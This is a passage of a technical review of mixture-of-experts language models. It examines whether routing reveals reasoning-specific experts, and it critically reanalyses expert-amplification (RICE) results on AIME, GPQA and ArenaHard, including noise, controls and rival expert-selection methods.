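If certain experts handled a certain kind of reasoning, we might expect two correct solutions to a problem to use mostly the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested this with 60 models' solutions to 30 questions from a mathematics competition (HMMT, February 2025). They ran the solutions through three mixture-of-experts models and recorded the routing. For each solution, they listed the busiest experts that together covered 80% of the load, then compared the lists with the same overlap measure as the "standing committee" study.

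The overlap in selected experts between different models' solutions to the same question was about 60%. This was no higher than the overlap between one model's solutions to different questions, and well below the overlap between one model's repeated solutions to the same question. The pattern held at every layer.

Two lists of 40 experts with a 60% overlap share 30 experts, or three quarters of each list, because overlap is measured against the 50 different experts the lists contain between them. Lists that cover 80% of the load are long, so they overlap a good deal by chance. If each contained 60% of a layer's experts, two random lists would overlap by about 43%.

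The result shows that a solution's author affects routing about as much as its question does. This strongly supports the worry that wording and style determine which experts run on thinking text. It is weaker evidence against the existence of experts for mathematical reasoning in general, because all the texts are competition mathematics and an expert that ran on every solution would be in both lists each time. The comparison also omits pairs that differ in both question and author, which would show how much a shared question adds.

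### Routing on prompts and during generation

Several studies described earlier recorded routing while a model read a prompt. To find out whether this predicts routing during the response, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave Ling-mini, a model tuned to follow instructions, three types of paired prompts:

- different concepts, with instructions to explain both in the same style
- the same concept, with instructions to use plain language in one prompt and mathematical language in the other
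- AIME problems, with instructions to solve them in different languages

In all three cases, expert use was nearly identical for the two prompts. Once Ling-mini started to write, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others. Nothing in the prompts predicted which pairs would diverge.

Three types of pairs are too few to say how often this happens, and prompts that differ by only a few words should have similar routing anyway. But the finding is enough to rule out the common shortcut of using routing on the prompt to identify the experts that run while a model reasons. The "standing committee" study measured routing at the last token of exam questions, so its committees could be quite different from those experts. Routing at an opening thinking marker has the same limitation when the chat template supplies the marker, because the marker is then part of the prompt.

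### Unrelated prompts in deep layers

In the deep layers of gpt-oss-20b, a 411-token question from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, activated nearly the same experts as a 2,500-token passage about the history of Wimbledon. As the model worked on its answer to the exam question, the experts it used became less similar to those activated by the Wimbledon passage.

Researchers used pruning to test whether the less-used experts mattered. They wrote a single paragraph, identified the 12 of 32 experts the model used most on it in each of the last layers, and removed the other 20. Doing this in up to two layers raised the model's average prediction loss (how badly it predicts the next token) by less than 10% on prompts from four topics. The loss rose substantially when the text also included responses, whether gpt-oss-20b or another model had written them. An expert that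 seems unnecessary on prompts can therefore be important for responses.

The authors suspect the cause is gpt-oss-20b's fixed way of starting its output. In both examples they print, its reasoning begins with "We need to". Deep layers prepare the next output, so if every response starts alike, the hidden states there may become alike too. Removing the chat template reduced the effect, which supports this explanation. But the explanation best fits the end of a prompt, and it less clearly explains why tokens in the middle of a long passage about tennis should be affected.

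The paper's abstract reports this pattern in deeper layers "especially in reasoning models", but the evidence comes mostly from this one model. ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, which is not a reasoning model, did not show a comparable effect, but the two models also differ in many other ways. In the models without the effect, repeating the input up to 12 times made the router select increasingly similar experts for unrelated texts. So a strong shared component in the hidden states can produce the pattern without any reasoning.

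### What an active expert reveals about thinking tokens

If a router selects an expert more often for thinking tokens than for other tokens, the hidden states of thinking tokens fall more often in the region where that expert scores highly. This could be because of the tokens' wording, their position after a certain marker or template, or the reasoning itself. The router's scores alone are not enough to tell which of these is the cause.

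These are easy to mistake for one another, even with access to the whole hidden state. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the hidden states of Qwen3-14B (with thinking off) to recognise deductive, inductive and abductive problems, and it was 100% accurate. But each type of problem came from a different dataset, so the classifier could have learned to recognise the datasets instead. After they removed the information that predicted the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to chance (33.5%).

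That fall was inevitable because each dataset represented exactly one type of reasoning, so removing one label also removed the other. The paper's conclusion that the separation is "entirely" due to format therefore doesn't follow. The study does show that perfect separation is no evidence of separate kinds of reasoning when the labels coincide with something simpler, as labels based on the thinking span also do.

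### Why geometry does not rule out a function

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick say in their paper's title that routing reflects geometry, "not necessarily domain expertise". The word "necessarily" matters because every choice a linear router makes has a geometric cause, even if it sends all difficult inferences to one expert. If hidden states encode reasoning, the router can use that information.

There is some evidence that directions in a model's hidden states influence backtracking. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) extracts a direction that separates high from low stated confidence. Pushing the hidden states along this direction also changed how likely the model was to backtrack, and it shortened responses by up to about 1,300 tokens or lengthened them by up to about 2,500, with little loss of accuracy. *Reasoning-Finetuning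 Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a direction in Llama-3.1-8B, a model without reasoning training, that causes backtracking when added to the hidden states of a reasoning model. The paper presents this as proof that such a direction exists and leaves most of the mechanism unexplained.

These two results make it plausible that a router row could align with a direction for doubt, though neither is about experts. If so, the router would select that row's expert more often when the model is about to reconsider. Researchers could test this by adding such a direction to the hidden states and recording which experts gain or lose tokens.

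Training also matches each expert to the hidden states of the tokens the router sends it. Ahrac and colleagues show that when a router selects an expert for a token, the updates to the expert's router row and input weights both point along that token's hidden state. In OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, experts with higher router scores had stronger internal activations.

They then removed the component along an expert's router row from that expert's input, while keeping the selected experts and routing weights the same. For comparison, they removed components along 32 other directions taken from the expert's weights. In 15 of OLMoE's 16 layers, removing the router's direction raised the prediction loss between 1.6 and 54 times as much as the median comparison. So the experts use the information that the router uses to select them. This is good evidence of a real division of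 labour, but it doesn't show whether the experts specialise in reasoning or in something simpler, such as punctuation.

Another of their experiments supports the geometric account. They replaced the trained router with a simple rule that keeps a running average of the hidden states each expert has received and sends each new token to the experts whose averages are closest to its hidden state. The model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose by only 2.6%, from 15.01 to 15.40. Routing tokens by the similarity of their hidden states therefore works nearly as well as using a trained router, at least in a model of this size.

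Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, reply to the geometric argument by looking inside experts. In six models, they ranked neurons by their contribution to the output, including the effect of the routing weight, and kept the top 6.25% in each layer. Two samples of text shared 58% to 74% of these neurons if they came from the same domain and 15% to 24% if they came from different domains. Most of this gap remained when they compared only kinds of token that occur in every domain, so individual words don't explain it.

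An expert can therefore run in several domains and do different work in each, which a record of selected experts would not show. The finding could help the case for reasoning experts, but format is again a reason for caution. Multiple-choice and free-text versions of the same content shared only 35% of their top neurons on average, compared with 61% to 67% for two samples in the same format. The study compares domains and formats and does not measure reasoning.

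### A model with an expert for each task

Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* that a router could send each task to its own expert in a very simple language. A task consists of sentence templates and a dictionary of facts. For example, one task might have the template "_ is in _" and the pairs Paris–France and Madrid–Spain, and another the template "_ is spoken widely in _" and the pairs English–Canada and Hindi–India.

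Their model has one layer and selects one expert per token. It works in three steps:

1. One attention head records the template and the position within it, while another records the subject, such as Paris.
2. The router uses only the template information and selects the expert for that task.
3. The expert predicts the next word of the template or looks up the fact.

An expert needs at most *L* × *t* + *N* neurons, where *L* is the maximum length of a template, *t* is the number of templates for the task and *N* is a limit on the size of its dictionary. The expert's size therefore depends on its own task, not on how many other tasks the model can do.

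Here the router selects an expert based on the hidden state's position, and that expert handles one task, so geometry and function clearly coincide. But the router distinguishes tasks only by their wording, so asking for the same fact with another task's template would send the token to the wrong expert.

The proof also seems to assume, although the theorem doesn't state it, that the words so far are enough to identify the task. Both templates above begin with a subject followed by "is", so the template information is the same after "Paris is" as after "English is". The router ignores the subject, so it can't yet send the two sentences to different experts.

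A proof that suitable parameters exist doesn't show that training will find them, and in the paper's experiments ordinary training didn't. The authors trained small one-layer models on sentences built from Wikidata facts. Ordinary training spread the tasks across the experts without a clear pattern, and adding a load-balancing loss didn't change this. Clear task experts appeared only with an added loss that specified which expert the router should use for each task. Accuracy was similar in all three cases (89.6%, 90.1% and 91.2% with 20 tasks and seven experts), so the models could do the tasks about as well without dedicated experts.

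The tasks require looking up facts but no chain of inferences, and the paper leaves multi-step reasoning in deeper models to future work. Its result means a reasoning expert is possible in principle, but the only training method that reliably produced specialists used task labels, which the balancing rules of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 do not use.

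## What happens when the selected experts are amplified

Wang, Chen and colleagues tested whether their two top-ranked experts affect reasoning by amplifying them. They multiplied the two experts' routing weights while the model ran and counted how many problems it then solved. The method, called Reinforcing Cognitive Experts (RICE), requires no training.

The router still selects experts as usual. If it selects either of the two, the software multiplies that expert's weight by a fixed factor, which was 64 in the main tests. Otherwise, the software changes nothing.

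A factor of 64 is a very large change. If a layer's eight selected experts have equal weights, each has 0.125. Multiplying one of them by 64 raises it to 8, while the other seven still add up to 0.875. The amplified expert then has 8/8.875, or about 90%, of the total weight. For any factor *f*, its share is:

$$\text{share} = \frac{f}{f + 7}$$

The total weight also rises, from 1 to 8.875. A variant with renormalisation divides all eight weights by the new total so they add up to 1 again. The amplified expert then has a weight of 0.90 and each of the others has 0.014.

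The two variants do quite different things to a layer's output. In the earlier example with two selected experts, A had an output of (10, 0) and B had an output of (0, 5). Here is the effect of amplifying B by 64:

| | Weight of A | Weight of B | Layer's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.6 | 0.4 | (6, 2) |
| B amplified | 0.6 | 25.6 | (6, 128) |
| B amplified, then renormalised | 0.02 | 0.98 | (0.2, 4.9) |

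Without renormalisation, expert A contributes as much as before, but the amplified expert B contributes far more. With renormalisation, the output has an ordinary length, but A contributes almost nothing. Renormalised amplification is therefore close to switching off the other selected experts, and a better score could come from their absence.

The software amplifies each expert wherever the router selects it, including while the model reads the question and writes the final answer. The marker score favoured experts that run at the opening marker, but they can run on many other tokens too. Amplifying expert (29, 126) also changes the hidden states that reach layer 39, so it can change how often the router there selects expert (39, 182). If accuracy improves, the cause could be amplification at the marker, during the working or while the model reads the question. Amplifying the experts at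 only one of these stages at a time would separate their effects.

### Results with one answer per problem

The main tests used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token and so gives one answer per problem. The problems came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, 30 from each year.

| Model | Problems | Normal | Amplified | Change in problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
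| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 83.3% | +3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2025 | 63.3% | 73.3% | +3 |
| Qwen3-235B | AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 86.7% | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 73.3% | +2 |

Across the four tests, correct answers rose from 87 to 95 out of 120, and no test score fell. In their NeurIPS abstract, Wang, Chen and colleagues claim "noticeable and consistent improvements" in accuracy.

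One example of the gain is a problem that asks for the side length of a hexagon, which is 80. In the abridged transcript of the normal run, DeepSeek-R1 tries one approach after another, usually starting with "Alternatively". It proposes 80, then 75/2, then 1200/23, then 80 again, and finally settles on 1200/23. The amplified run also switches approach, and its transcript includes the word "struggling". It guesses that the answer is related to the harmonic mean of the three given lengths and concludes with 80.

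The guess was good, since 1/200 + 1/240 + 1/300 = 1/80. But the transcript looks more like a different choice between candidates the model had already found than like repaired reasoning. The normal run wrote the correct answer twice before dropping it. On a problem like this, any small disturbance could change which candidate the model chooses.

### How the score depends on the factor

Wang, Chen and colleagues tried several factors and several numbers of experts on AIME 2024 before settling on two experts and a factor of 64. The table gives their results for the two experts in DeepSeek-R1, converted from percentages into problems solved out of 30. The second column comes from the formula above, with an assumed normal weight of 0.125 for the expert.

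| Factor | Expert's share of the weight | Solved without renormalisation | Solved with renormalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | 12.5% | 22 | 22 |
| 2 | 22% | 21 | 24 |
| 4 | 36% | 25 | 24 |
| 8 | 53% | 22 | 21 |
| 16 | 70% | 24 | 22 |
| 32 | 82% | 25 | 25 |
| 64 | 90% | 25 | 24 |
| 128 | 95% | 25 | 22 |
| 256 | 97% | 18 | 20 |
| 512 | 99% | 14 | 24 |
| 1,024 | 99% | 7 | 22 |

Without renormalisation, the model breaks down at large factors, solving only one problem at a factor of 2,048. Amplifying any other active expert this much would probably do similar damage. Each later layer rescales the running representation before using it, so one very large addition makes everything else negligible.

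The renormalised runs support this explanation. At a factor of 1,024, the amplified expert has about 99% of the weight in both variants, yet the renormalised model solved 22 problems. The model therefore breaks because of the size of the addition, rather than one expert's dominance over the other seven.

The last three renormalised runs also indicate how noisy the scores are. The expert's share of the weight barely changes between factors of 256, 512 and 1,024, so the three interventions are almost identical. Yet they scored 20, 24 and 22, a spread of four problems, so a single run is not enough to establish a gain of three.

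A real effect should also follow some pattern as the factor rises. Without renormalisation, the scores go from 22 to 21, 25, 22 and 24, then stay at 25 for factors from 32 to 128. That is an odd dose-response curve, although the plateau counts in the method's favour. With renormalisation, there is no trend. The ten amplified runs average 22.8 problems, or 76.0%.

### Results with sixteen answers per problem

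In an appendix, Wang, Chen and colleagues repeated the AIME tests with sampling, which picks each token at random according to its probability. They generated 16 answers per problem with a temperature of 0.6, which makes the more probable tokens even more likely to be picked, and a top-p of 0.95, which excludes the least probable ones. They used these answers to estimate pass@1, the average share of correct answers, and pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight answers is correct.

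| Model and problems | pass@1, normal | pass@1, amplified | pass@8, normal | pass@8, amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 74.8% | 76.0% | 88.3% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 68.5% | 67.7% | 84.7% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, AIME 2024 | 84.0% | 85.0% | 93.0% | 91.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, AIME 2025 | 82.7% | 82.1% | 88.3% | 89.7% |

The ten-point gains in the greedy scores do not appear in these results. DeepSeek-R1's pass@1 rose by 1.2 points on AIME 2024 and fell by 0.8 points on AIME 2025, and Qwen3 also improved on the first and declined on the second. The four changes in pass@1 average +0.2 points. Pass@8 rose in three tests and fell in the fourth, with an average change of 0.6 points. These figures are based on 480 answers per test, compared with 30 for the greedy scores, so they deserve much more weight.

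The effect on length also differed between greedy decoding and sampling. With greedy decoding, amplification shortened DeepSeek-R1's average answer on AIME 2024 from 9,291 to 8,317 tokens. With sampling, its answers became 2% longer on AIME 2024 and 4% longer on AIME 2025, while Qwen3's became 1% to 2% shorter. These tests therefore don't consistently support the abstract's claim of better "cognitive efficiency" either.

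### Whether sampling hides the effect

Wang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge the discrepancy and suggest that top-p sampling "partially dilutes" the method's effect. They present the greedy results as evidence of the method's value, because a user gets a correct answer in one attempt without having to generate and check many.

The results are a poor fit for one possible explanation, that sampling dilutes the benefit of amplification. Two of the four changes in pass@1 are losses, whereas a diluted benefit would be a smaller gain. Sampling also draws on the same probabilities as greedy decoding, and at a temperature of 0.6 it usually picks the most probable token when the model is confident. If amplification made good steps more probable, sampled answers should improve too.

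The gain fell from 10.0 points to 1.2 even on AIME 2024, the benchmark used to select the experts. The paper also describes the problem as limited generalisation from AIME 2024 to AIME 2025, but that does not explain the drop on AIME 2024.

On both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, most of the gain in DeepSeek-R1's greedy score came from an unlucky normal run and a lucky amplified run. On AIME 2025, the normal greedy run scored 5.2 points below its sampled average, and the amplified greedy run scored 5.6 points above its own. Those deviations add up to 10.8 points, and subtracting the 0.8-point drop in the sampled average gives the 10.0-point gain. On AIME 2024, the normal run was 1.5 points below its average and the amplified run was 7.3 points above.

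Without amplification, Qwen3 scored 66.7% on AIME 2025 with greedy decoding and averaged 82.7% with sampling. That 16-point gap is too large to put down to luck, so greedy decoding seems to have harmed the model on these problems. Amplification raised the greedy score only to 73.3%, so a user who wanted more correct answers from Qwen3 would gain far more by switching to sampling.

A narrower version of the paper's explanation could still be right. Greedy decoding may have faults, such as getting stuck on one approach, and a strong push from an amplified expert may sometimes free the model. Amplification would then help less under sampling, because the randomness already frees the model. But amplification would then be correcting a fault in decoding, and amplifying an unrelated expert might work just as well.

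### What thirty problems can show

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points, so DeepSeek-R1's improvement means it solved 25 problems instead of 22. The 95% confidence intervals are about 56% to 86% for 22 correct answers and about 66% to 93% for 25, so they mostly overlap.

Overlapping intervals aren't enough to decide whether amplification helped, because both runs used the same problems and a paired comparison is more sensitive. In the most favourable case, amplification would have turned three failures into successes and caused no new failures. If amplification had no real benefit and each change was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, all three would be gains one time in eight. If it fixed five failures and caused two new ones, the net gain would still be three, but the evidence would be weaker.

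Pooling the four greedy tests strengthens the evidence for the method, but a net gain of eight problems could come from different numbers of gains and losses. Eight gains and no losses would be convincing, since chance would produce that only one time in 256. Fourteen gains and six losses would be much less convincing, because chance would produce at least 14 gains out of 20 about 6% of the time.

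A simple model shows how much scores can vary between identical runs. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 always solves 17 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, never solves 3 and solves the other 10 half the time. It would then average 73% on single attempts and solve about 90% of the problems within eight attempts, close to the measured 74.8% and 88.3%. If it ran twice with no changes, the second run would solve at least three more problems than the first about 13% of the time.

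Greedy decoding should in principle give the same answer every time. But any change to the routing weights, even one unrelated to reasoning, can alter an early word and so change the rest of a 9,000-token answer. A greedy run with amplified experts is therefore much like a new random sample.

Under the same model, the difference between two averages should be accurate to within about 3.7 points when each problem has 16 sampled answers. A change of +1.2 points is therefore compatible with both no effect and a gain of almost 5 points, but hardly with a gain of 10.

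The greedy result on AIME 2024 is also less reliable because Wang, Chen and colleagues used the same 30 problems to rank the experts, choose the factor and the number of experts, and report the improvement. Picking the best of several noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. In the simple model, if amplification does nothing, a single run scores 25 or more about 5% of the time, but at least one of seven runs does so about a third of the time.

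This can't easily explain why four of the seven factors from 2 to 128 reached 25 without renormalisation. If the runs were independent, that would be very unlikely by chance. They aren't fully independent, because factors of 32, 64 and 128 disturb the model in similar ways, and 25 is also close to the most that DeepSeek-R1 can solve. Still, these four scores are the best sign in the greedy results that amplification has a real effect, at least on these problems.

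AIME 2025 is a fairer test because it was not used to select the experts. The normal DeepSeek-R1 solved 19 of its problems. Amplifying the experts raised this to 22 without renormalisation but left it at 19 with renormalisation. The authors conclude that leaving out renormalisation "demonstrates superior generalization". If they left it out because of this comparison, they used AIME 2025 both to choose the method and to test it.

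Testing more problems would help far more than testing more factors. The problems would also need to be harder if researchers want to repeat the test on recent models. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) lists open models' scores on 30 AIME problems, and most of the models solve between 26 and 29, which leaves them only one to four more to gain.

### The random-expert control

Amplifying any two experts might produce some gain, so Wang, Chen and colleagues also amplified a randomly chosen pair. This comparison is appropriate, but one random pair is too few. If the marker score had no value, the selected pair would beat one random pair about half the time, ignoring ties. It would have to beat all of 19 random pairs for that chance to fall to one in 20.

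A random pair of experts is also a poor comparison for the selected pair. The selected experts run reliably at the opening marker, but an average expert in DeepSeek-R1 has only about a 3% chance of running on any given token, so amplifying a random pair may not affect the opening marker at all. If the selected pair had a larger effect, it could be only because a disturbance at the start of the answer matters more than one elsewhere.

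A fairer control would use other experts that run at the opening markers. At each marker, layers 29 and 39 each run seven experts besides the selected one, which gives 49 other pairs with one expert from each layer. A researcher could amplify each pair by the same factor and see where the selected pair ranks. If it ranked first out of 50, luck would be an unlikely explanation. A middle rank would mean that the marker score added nothing beyond finding experts that run at the marker.

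### Science questions and general instructions

The abstract also claims that the benefits carry over to other subjects. To test this, the authors ran DeepSeek-R1 on the GPQA Diamond questions. They report percentages, but some of the subjects are so small that counts are easier to interpret:

| Experts amplified | Physics (of 86) | Chemistry (of 93) | Biology (of 19) | Total (of 198) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
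| None | 79 | 46 | 15 | 140 |
| Top two for mathematics | 77 | 47 | 15 | 139 |
| Top two for mathematics, renormalised | 78 | 49 | 13 | 140 |
| Top two for chemistry | 82 | 49 | 13 | 144 |

Amplifying the two experts selected on mathematics, which are also the top two for all subjects combined, lowered the total number of correct answers by one. Amplifying the chemistry pair did slightly better, with three more correct answers in physics, three more in chemistry and two fewer in biology. The drop in the biology score from 79.0% to 68.4% therefore reflects a difference of only two questions.

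Based on these figures, Wang, Chen and colleagues suggest that physics and chemistry reasoning reinforce each other and that overly specialised experts can harm general reasoning. The scores changed by only two or three questions, which is too few to support either idea. One of the two chemistry experts, (39, 182), is also in the mathematics pair, so the two pairs differ by only one expert.

The reported averages overstate the transfer. The average over AIME 2025 and the three sciences rises from 70.9% to 73.1%, but it gives 19 biology questions the same weight as 93 chemistry questions. When every question counts equally, the score rises from 159 to 161 out of 228, and the whole increase comes from AIME 2025.

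The researchers also checked whether amplification damages other abilities, using 50 of the 500 requests in ArenaHard, a test of how well a model follows instructions. GPT-4-Turbo compared each answer with one from an early version of GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.0% without amplification, 92.0% with the mathematics pair amplified, 93.0% with the biology pair and 94.0% with the chemistry pair. Its answers were less than 1% longer with the mathematics pair but 14% longer with the chemistry pair.

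With 50 requests, one clear win is worth two points, so the mathematics pair's improvement amounts to half a win. The results make severe damage unlikely, but the test couldn't detect a modest loss. It also leaves little room for a gain, because the normal model already beats its opponent so often. Judge models tend to rate longer answers higher, which could account for part of the chemistry pair's lead.

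The method relies on thinking markers, so it can be used only on models that write them. *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (2026) reports that it performs poorly on models without reasoning training.

### Comparison with prompts and restrictions on words

A user can also change how a model reasons by giving it instructions or by making certain words less likely. Wang, Chen and colleagues compared amplification with both approaches on DeepSeek-R1, again with one answer per problem. Their prompt, placed either before the opening marker or just after it, asked the model to follow each idea through and not give up halfway. They also adapted TIP, an earlier method that discourages the model from jumping between solutions, to make thinking words such as "Alternatively" less likely.

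| Method | AIME 2024 (of 30) | AIME 2025 (of 30) | Total (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 19 | 41 |
| Prompt after the marker | 23 | 20 | 43 |
| Prompt before the marker | 23 | 22 | 45 |
| Restricted words | 24 | 22 | 46 |
| Amplified experts | 25 | 22 | 47 |

Amplification scored highest, by one problem out of 60. Its reported average is 78.7%, but its two scores of 83.3% and 73.3% average 78.3%, so its lead over restricting words is 1.7 points instead of the stated 2.0. The abstract's claim that the method "substantially outperforms" the alternatives is hard to reconcile with so small a lead, particularly since amplification was tuned on half of those problems.

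All four methods beat the normal run. They may all reduce the model's tendency to abandon one approach for another, or the normal greedy run may have been unlucky, so that almost any change would bring an improvement. The sampled tests somewhat favour the second explanation. In those tests, the normal model averaged 71.7% for the two years together, or 43 problems out of 60, while its greedy run solved 41. The run with the prompt after the marker also solved 43.

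### What a successful amplification could support

A larger experiment might find that amplifying these two experts raises accuracy by several points, under both sampling and greedy decoding, and that amplifying other experts active at the same marker does not. That result would establish the second of the four claims set out at the start, that the experts influence thinking text. It would also show that the influence is useful and specific to those experts.

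The third claim, that reasoning fails without the expert, would still be open. All the existing results compare the normal model with one that gives the experts more weight, so the model might solve just as many problems if the router could never select expert (39, 182).

The size of the change also makes improvements hard to interpret. During training, no single expert in DeepSeek-R1 can have a weight above 1, so a weight of 8 gives the later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. An improvement at that weight might come from a side effect, such as making "Alternatively" less likely, that has little to do with what the expert normally does at a weight of 0.125. Gains at small factors would be better evidence about normal operation, but at a factor of 2 without renormalisation, DeepSeek-R1 solved one problem fewer than usual.

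The ArenaHard test can't support the fourth claim, that the experts serve reasoning and little else. Amplifying the experts left the ArenaHard scores roughly the same, but it also left the sampled AIME scores roughly the same, so the comparison doesn't show an effect specific to reasoning.

So far, the experiments support only the weakest form of the second claim. Changing the two experts changes what the model writes, and a large enough change ruins the output. The experiments don't establish whether these two influence reasoning more than their neighbours at the opening marker, because the sampled tests found almost no average gain and the only control was one random pair.

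## What removal and rival selection methods show

The amplification tests do not show whether the selected experts are necessary or whether another way of choosing experts works equally well. Since RICE appeared, other groups have tried rival selection methods and removed large numbers of experts, but rarely the ones RICE would select.

### Choosing experts by subject

In *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, Giang Do, Hung Le and Truyen Tran ignore thinking markers and look for experts that process the important words of a subject, such as biology. A token counts as important if deleting it makes the model's predictions noticeably worse. Deleting every token in turn would take too long, so they estimate the effect from a gradient, which measures how much the prediction loss would change if the token's initial vector changed slightly:

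$$r_i = \lVert \mathbf{e}_i \odot \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i} \mathcal{L} \rVert$$

Here **e** is the token's initial vector, *L* is the loss, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The highest-scoring tokens (between 15% and 50% of the total) count as domain-specific and the rest as common. Each expert then gets a score:

$$g = P(\text{runs}) \times \left[P(\text{specific} \mid \text{runs}) - P(\text{common} \mid \text{runs})\right]$$

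An expert that runs on 10% of tokens, 70% of them domain-specific, scores 0.10 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.04. If most of an expert's tokens are domain-specific, running more often raises its score. The marker score behind RICE instead favours experts that rarely run.

The method uses only the text of the questions, so it doesn't require generating long answers first. To steer the model, Do, Le and Tran multiply the routing weights of the chosen experts, usually by a factor between 2 and 5. In one test, they tripled the weight of only the top-scoring expert in each of ten models, using a tenth of the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. All the models improved, by 3% to 45%, and the authors conclude that each model has at least one expert for mathematics.

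Ten improvements out of ten would be very unlikely if steering were as likely to hurt as to help. But this test compares each steered model only with the same model unsteered, so amplifying other frequently activated experts might have helped too.

Their own tuning experiment gives a reason for doubt. They varied the factor for 20 biology experts in GPT-OSS-20B, which answered 76.4% of the biology questions correctly without steering. A factor of 5 raised this to 78.7%, and a factor of 50 lowered it to 68.0%. A factor of 0.1, which nearly turns the experts off, gave 77.0%, the same as a factor of 10. If biology depended on these experts, turning them down should have lowered the score. Amplifying 5, 10 or 50 experts instead of 20 gave a lower score than no steering. The main results list the same 78.7% for this model and subject, so the reported gain is the best of several settings tried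 on the same questions.

### How RICE did in the comparison

Do, Le and Tran also ran RICE on four models. The MMLU-Pro figures are averages over mathematics, biology, physics and chemistry, and the GPQA figures are averages over the three sciences.

| Model | Problems | Unsteered | RICE | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | MMLU-Pro | 81.7% | 82.4% | 83.3% |
| | GPQA Diamond | 64.4% | 54.5% | 69.5% |
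| | AIME 2024 | 56.7% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| | AIME 2025 | 46.7% | 46.7% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | MMLU-Pro | 66.1% | 66.9% | 69.6% |
| | GPQA Diamond | 51.9% | 36.4% | 56.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MMLU-Pro | 63.4% | 61.0% | 67.1% |
| | GPQA Diamond | 52.5% | 53.6% | 79.5% |
| | AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 56.7% | 77.3% |
| | AIME 2025 | 66.3% | 46.7% | 78.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | MMLU-Pro | 69.8% | 82.1% | 84.4% |
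| | GPQA Diamond | 65.6% | 64.1% | 72.4% |

Counting each subject separately gives 32 comparisons. Domain experts beat RICE in 31 of them and tied with it in the other. RICE beat the unsteered model in 14, lost to it in 15 and tied with it in 3. This split fits the near-zero average effect in the sampled tests of Wang, Chen and colleagues.

RICE does not clearly lose in this table, though. Qwen3-30B Instruct writes no thinking span, so the marker score has nothing to count. Some of the unsteered scores also look wrong. The Thinking model scored lower than the Instruct model on all seven subject tests, which suggests that something other than ability lowered its scores, such as a limit on answer length. GPT-OSS-120B got 50.2% on MMLU-Pro chemistry without steering, 78.0% with RICE, 79.2% with domain experts and 79.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. These three unrelated changes produced nearly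 the same gain, so they probably all removed the same obstacle, which is unlikely to be a lack of chemistry knowledge.

Three of the AIME figures (66.3%, 77.3% and 78.6%) cannot come from a single run on 30 problems, but the others can, so the comparison may mix single runs with averages.

Do, Le and Tran object to RICE because, they argue, thinking experts vary substantially between samples and domains, so experts chosen on one set of problems won't suit another. They say this in their discussion of earlier work and give no measurement there to support it. The published lists for DeepSeek-R1 only partly support the objection, since the same two experts led in mathematics and physics, while most of the others appeared in only one subject. RICE's losses on GPQA are consistent with the objection, but a poorly chosen amplification factor would also cause losses.

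### Choosing experts by their effect on the output

In *What Gets Activated*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish how often a router selects an expert from how much that expert matters. They call an expert a domain expert if the router selects it often and confidently on one kind of text, and a driver expert if disturbing it changes the model's predictions a lot.

To find driver experts, they run the model normally and record its probabilities for the next token, *P*. They then disturb the router's scores by one unit, run the model again and record the new probabilities, *Q*. The causal effect of expert *i* is the distance between the two:

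$$\text{CE}_i = D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, Q_i)$$

This is a real intervention, but it changes some experts' weights more than others'. If the disturbance raises one expert's score by 1, a softmax router multiplies that expert's weight by about 2.7 before rescaling. A weight of 0.50 rises to 0.73, while a weight of 0.05 rises only to about 0.13. The measure therefore favours experts that already have large weights, which by itself produces some overlap with frequently selected experts.

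Hu and colleagues say that the two sets may share some experts, but their main results give no figure for the overlap. Their down-weighting tests provide indirect evidence. They multiplied the router scores of each group by a factor below 1, such as 0.8, in three older models without reasoning training:

| | Mixtral | DeepSeek-MoE | Qwen1.5-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, normal | 80.1% | 84.6% | 81.2% |
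| Domain experts turned down | 78.1% | 81.3% | 80.4% |
| Driver experts turned down | 75.2% | 75.8% | 75.0% |
| MMLU, normal | 63.2% | 47.6% | 60.1% |
| Domain experts turned down | 63.0% | 45.5% | 59.0% |
| Driver experts turned down | 62.5% | 47.0% | 59.1% |

The driver experts and the domain experts can't be the same group, because turning them down had different effects. In mathematics, turning down the driver experts lowered scores by 4.9 to 8.8 points, while turning down the domain experts lowered them by 0.8 to 3.3. So the experts that a router selects often on mathematics are not necessarily the ones the answers depend on most. On MMLU, however, turning down the domain experts had the larger effect in two of the three models.

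When the experts are turned up, the two groups' mathematics scores are identical to four decimal places in all three models. Two groups that behave so differently when turned down are unlikely to match this closely, so someone probably copied one row into the other.

The tables also include no random or equally active experts for comparison. On MMLU, Hu and colleagues associate driver experts with "what", "how", "because" and "therefore", which are much like the words that activated the "standing committee". An expert could have a large causal effect because it handles common connecting words.

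### Removing experts tied to thinking

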